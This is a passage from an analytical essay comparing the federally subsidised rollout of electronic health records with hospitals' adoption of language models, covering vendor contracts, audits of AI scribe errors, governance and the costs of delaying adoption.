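If outside demands were the main problem, language models could make it worse. When an AI scribe can write a longer note with almost no extra work for the doctor, an insurer has less reason to limit what it asks for. Wachter told KFF that the early evidence on costs is not very positive, because every side is using AI to get a better payment.

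Wachter does not measure how much each cause contributed, and he admits he was wrong to expect the EHR itself to be the solution. His account is still a good reason to doubt that the features in the argument above explain most of the disappointment.

### HITECH with the same money and no deadline

One way to judge how much the subsidy's schedule mattered is to imagine that Congress had offered doctors and hospitals the same payments but let them start whenever they liked. A doctor who could collect $44,000 by starting in 2012 could then have collected the same amount by starting in 2016.

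Clinics could then have waited for better products, and vendors would have found it harder to sell poor ones. Customers would also have had time to read their contracts, and some would have bargained harder.

But many of the problems would have remained. Koppel and Kreda criticized hold-harmless clauses in March 2009, two years before the payments began, and the order entry errors in Philadelphia were even older. Doctors would still have earned the money by entering orders, whether or not this prevented any injuries. Hospitals would have had no more reason to test their installed systems or to tell each other about defects.

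Waiting would also have harmed some patients. At the hypothetical hospital where CPOE cuts preventable drug injuries from 100 a year to 47, a two-year wait leads to 106 more injuries. A clinic that loses nothing by waiting may also keep putting off the purchase, because next year's product will probably be better. And if Congress had fixed the total budget and paid applicants in the order they applied, they would have faced a new deadline, because the money could have run out before they applied.

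The deadline therefore helps explain hurried purchases and weak bargaining, but few of the software's safety problems. Hospitals face no federal deadline for adopting language models, which is only mildly reassuring.

### What language models share with EHRs

| Feature of the EHR rollout | Language models in hospitals |
|---|---|
| Federal payments that shrank for late adopters | Absent |
| Rewards for use rather than benefit | Present at some employers |
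| Safety that buyers can't judge from a demonstration | Present |
| Safety that depends on the deployer's setup | Present, though the choice of model may matter more |
| Contracts that limit the vendor's liability | Present |
| Contracts that restrict discussion of defects | Weaker in large developers' standard terms |
| Difficulty of switching the product off | Weaker for scribes so far |

In *AI, the healthcare industry's private-sector-led revolution*, Perez (2026) considers AI's lack of a subsidy its most important difference from electronic health records. He cites a report that HITECH's incentives for adopting those records had cost $36 billion by 2019, and argues that competition gives AI "more staying power and greater prospects for success".

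Private demand does help, because a hospital spending its own money has good reason to drop a disappointing tool. But competition mainly improves what buyers can see. A clinic will soon notice whether a scribe saves time, but it may never notice that the scribe left out an allergy. EHR vendors also competed, and Perez mentions more than 700 of them, yet confusing order screens persisted.

Private money can also distort a market. Perez reports that startups with some AI component received 62% of venture funding for digital health in 2025, and that it is unclear whether they deliver enough value to become profitable. A company funded by investors can sell below cost, so its current price may not predict what a hospital will pay later. Perez also expects mergers and closures, which could leave hospitals with software that nobody supports.

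In *Déjà Vu?*, Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) identify three differences between the periods of EHR and AI adoption. The regulatory and legislative context has changed, the workforce has less capacity to absorb new work, and the pace of change is faster. The last two make a repeat of the EHR's problems more likely. The regulatory difference could help, because hospitals don't have to meet anything like Meaningful Use to be paid for AI, but it could also hurt, because ONC has removed the labels for predictive tools.

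Language models are also more general than EHRs. ONC could test how an EHR handled drug orders because everyone knew people would use it for them. An employee can give a chat assistant a new task by typing a request, and the assistant may never have been tested on that task. Hospitals already use AI for many purposes. Richwine and colleagues asked about 16 predictive and generative uses and found that hospitals with at least one had an average of 9.4.

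Hospitals haven't limited AI to paperwork. In the survey, 41% used predictive AI to recommend treatments, and 54% used some form of AI for clinical decision support. Wachter considers scribes a modest gain, and he told Tradeoffs that by starting with them, health care had learned not to "go too far too fast". The survey is some evidence against that claim, but it doesn't refute it, because some of these tools may be much older than scribes.

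Language models in hospitals also depend directly on EHRs. Wachter now describes the EHR as the foundation for useful AI. *Maximizing the ability of health IT and AI to improve patient safety* (Singh, Sittig and Classen, 2024) lists interoperability among the areas to examine when deploying AI safely. If a hospital never fixed the errors in its EHR data, some of them can carry over to the language model.

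Language models can also be compared with earlier medical AI. Kayser (2026), in *AI Chief*, reports that Philip Payne, the chief health AI officer at BJC HealthCare and WashU Medicine, warned of "real danger" in treating medical AI as new. Payne was referring to AI research since the 1950s and 1960s, though people sometimes make the same complaint about ignoring the EHR years. The earlier research offers a different lesson from EHR adoption. According to Wachter, early medical AI failed partly because its developers began with diagnosis, the hardest task.

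On the same panel, Rohit Chandra of Cleveland Clinic called current AI "probably the most immature version that we're going to see" and said that hospitals need room to experiment. He and Payne could both be right, because old research can help a hospital decide what to measure even if it is of little use for predicting what next year's model will be able to do.

### A vendor that can change every hospital overnight

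The history of EHR adoption offers less guidance on sudden changes that affect every customer. An equivalent change would be an EHR vendor altering the software at 1,000 hospitals overnight, including the settings each hospital had chosen.

This would have advantages. If the software confused kilograms with pounds, the vendor could fix it everywhere by morning. The vendor could also turn on the most important warnings at every hospital, which might close much of the gap between the best and worst Leapfrog scores.

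The vendor could spread a new fault just as quickly. Suppose 1,000 hospitals across the country each produce 1,000 notes a day, and an update adds a serious error to one note in 1,000. That is about one bad note per hospital per day, or 1,000 in total. A hospital that audits 100 notes a month has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of them that month. If all the hospitals pooled their audits, they would see about 100.

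The vendor could instead release the update to ten hospitals for a week, which would produce about 70 bad notes rather than 7,000. But a small release makes the fault harder to find. The ten hospitals would have to check about 3,000 notes between them that week to have a 95% chance of catching the error at least once.

Vendors that run language models on their own servers are already close to this position, although customers can keep some control through their instructions and contracts. In Colliver's interview, Wachter explained why this makes regulation difficult: "the AI you approved yesterday might evolve to give different answers tomorrow". One-time certification was a weak safeguard for EHRs and is weaker still for a product that changes this often. Pooled reporting, however, is more valuable for language models because one vendor's mistake can affect all its customers at once.

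### Do the remedies carry over?

Poon and colleagues draw five lessons from EHR adoption, based on their own experience and published research: respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and build for the long term. The lessons are sensible, but a hospital could apply all five to other new software, such as a payroll system, so their usefulness is weak evidence that language models resemble EHRs in particular.

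Sittig and Singh (2024), in *Recommendations to ensure safety of AI in real-world clinical care*, take what they call a sociotechnical approach, in which safety depends on people, work and organization as well as software. UTHealth Houston's *New guidance for ensuring AI safety in clinical care published in JAMA* (2024) summarizes their advice, which includes testing AI in real conditions, having a committee of experts from several fields review each request for a new tool, training clinicians in the risks and telling patients when AI is used in their care. Sittig and Singh drew on expert opinion, published research and their experience of assessing health IT. As with EHRs, there is little evidence on how much harm such measures prevent.

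Committees can also approve a tool and then forget about it. Wachter told KFF that when he chaired UCSF's patient safety committee, it introduced many fixes after bad errors but did not often check a year later whether they still worked. He thinks that hospitals, with hundreds of AI tools to watch, will have to use AI to monitor them. He may well be right, but the error rate in Fox's audit of scribes depended heavily on how strict the AI reviewers were, which is a reason for caution about relying on AI monitoring.

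Holding those best placed to know and reduce a tool's risks accountable may suit AI better than it suited EHRs. Ehrenfeld's association wants this approach for AI, with accountability resting, for example, with the tool's developer or "those mandating physician use of the AI tool". The last group matters because an employer that requires doctors to use a scribe and sets their schedules has more control than the doctors do over how carefully they review notes.

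### Competing readings of the history

Many people think hospitals should put safeguards in place before they expand their use of AI. Industry leaders told Dyrda (2026), in *The most dangerous trends in health IT*, that the most dangerous trend was AI outpacing governance, security and workforce readiness. The history of EHR adoption supports their concern, because hospitals had the most bargaining power before they signed contracts and became dependent on a product. An early disaster could also set back useful tools. Wachter expects AI to kill a patient eventually, and he thinks hospitals should start with safer uses to build enough trust to withstand such a death.

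Some hospitals seem to have waited. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals in 2024 whether they checked most of their predictive tools for accuracy and bias and monitored them after launch.

| Local checks on predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 19% | 52% |
| One | 61% | 18% | 21% |
| Two | 55% | 21% | 24% |
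| All three | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were about as likely as those that did one to be using generative AI or planning to soon, but more of them were still at the planning stage. This is consistent with careful hospitals taking an extra year to prepare. Ownership could also explain the difference, since 51% of for-profit hospitals were planning to adopt within a year and only 7% already had. The least careful hospitals, those that did no checks, were the least likely to have generative AI.

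Meaningful Use required vendors to build specific features, which took them years. Opponents of early rules argue from this that a rule can outlast the problem it was meant to solve, while doctors keep ticking the boxes it created. This risk is greater for language models, because they change faster than regulators can rewrite a rule. If regulators had required a review screen designed for the AI scribes of 2024, vendors might still have to use it after someone had invented a better one.

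This is a good argument against rules that specify a design, but a much weaker one against rules that specify a result. A regulator could require that clinicians catch 90% of planted errors and let vendors decide how. The EHR usability tests had the opposite fault, since they had no pass mark. Poor designs lasted partly because of rules, but also because a hospital that has built its work around one vendor's screens will find it expensive to leave, whatever the government does.

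Gianrico Farrugia, the chief executive of the Mayo Clinic, told Wachter that going too slow with AI was far riskier than going too fast. Wachter agrees, and argues in Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026) that people should compare AI with the health care patients get now, with its long waits and preventable errors, rather than with perfection. The evidence on order entry supports this view. The injuries that delay causes are easy to overlook because nobody files a report about them.

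Whether delay is worthwhile depends on how much good the tool does. Suppose a tool prevents 60 injuries a year and causes 10, and a year's delay would allow the hospital to add safeguards that halve the harm. The delay would lead to 50 more injuries that year, and the safeguards would then prevent five a year, so it would take ten years to make up the difference. If the tool prevented only 12 injuries a year and caused 10, the delay would lead to two more injuries, and the safeguards would make up the difference in about five months.

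CPOE probably resembled the first tool, but nobody has shown that an ambient scribe does. Its proven benefits are modest time savings and less exhausted doctors. These are worth having, but a patient is unlikely to die because a clinic spent three months testing a scribe. The argument that delay does harm is stronger where a language model gives people help they could not otherwise get.

Hospitals can also avoid some of this conflict by starting with the safeguards that are hard or impossible to add after launch. These are keeping logs, measuring how things work before the tool arrives, and negotiating the contract before staff depend on the product. Most of them take weeks rather than years. Hospitals can improve training and the review screen later.

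### Outside hospitals

Many language models are used in places that, unlike hospitals, have no licensed reviewer, no accreditor and no tradition of reporting incidents. This difference is easy to exaggerate, because hospitals' own protections are weaker than they look. Hospitals fail to record about half of patient harm. The Joint Commission's AI guidance is meant "to be flexibly interpreted", according to the announcement quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Why the Joint Commission/CHAI Collaboration Around AI Makes Perfect Sense*.

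Even a licensed reviewer can be a poor safeguard. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter relays a question from Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, who asks whether it is fair to make a doctor responsible for catching an error when the AI was right the last 20 times. The doctor's trust may rest on luck, since a tool that is wrong one time in 20 will still be right 20 times in a row about 36% of the time.

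In UCSF Magazine's *Is AI the Cure for Health Care's Biggest Challenges?*, Wachter nevertheless considers a doctor's involvement essential for now. A doctor can at least recognize an absurd answer and knows what to ask next. Wachter worries more about patients who use chatbots alone, because they may not know which facts matter. A doctor would ask someone with a headache whether their neck hurts or bright light bothers them, whereas a chatbot might just suggest a painkiller. A tenant asking about an eviction notice or a shop owner asking about dismissing an employee may also not know which facts matter.

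When no expert will review the output, the deployer can limit what the model does. Wachter cites a program in Utah that lets an AI company refill prescriptions without a doctor's review. It covers only less dangerous drugs, and a patient who reports a reaction is referred to a doctor. A bank or a landlord could let a model handle routine requests and pass unusual ones to a person, though someone would have to test whether the model recognizes them.

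In some other settings, errors are easier to catch or undo than in hospitals, or do less harm. Programmers can run automatic tests on code and reverse a bad change, and a lawyer can look up a citation. A clumsy draft at an advertising agency may do no lasting damage. The consequences of an error depend on the task more than on the industry, so an office that uses one model to write newsletters and to screen job applicants needs much stricter checks on the screening.

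Incident reporting is hardest to replace where the person harmed cannot see the error. Suppose a city benefits office uses a language model to summarize applications and refuses 5,000 of them in a year. In 2% of the refusals, the summary left out a document that would have changed the decision, so 100 people were wrongly refused. If one in ten of those people appeals, the office will receive their ten appeals among many others and may treat each as a caseworker's mistake. A second caseworker who read the full files for 300 randomly chosen refusals, including uncontested ones, would find about six of these errors.
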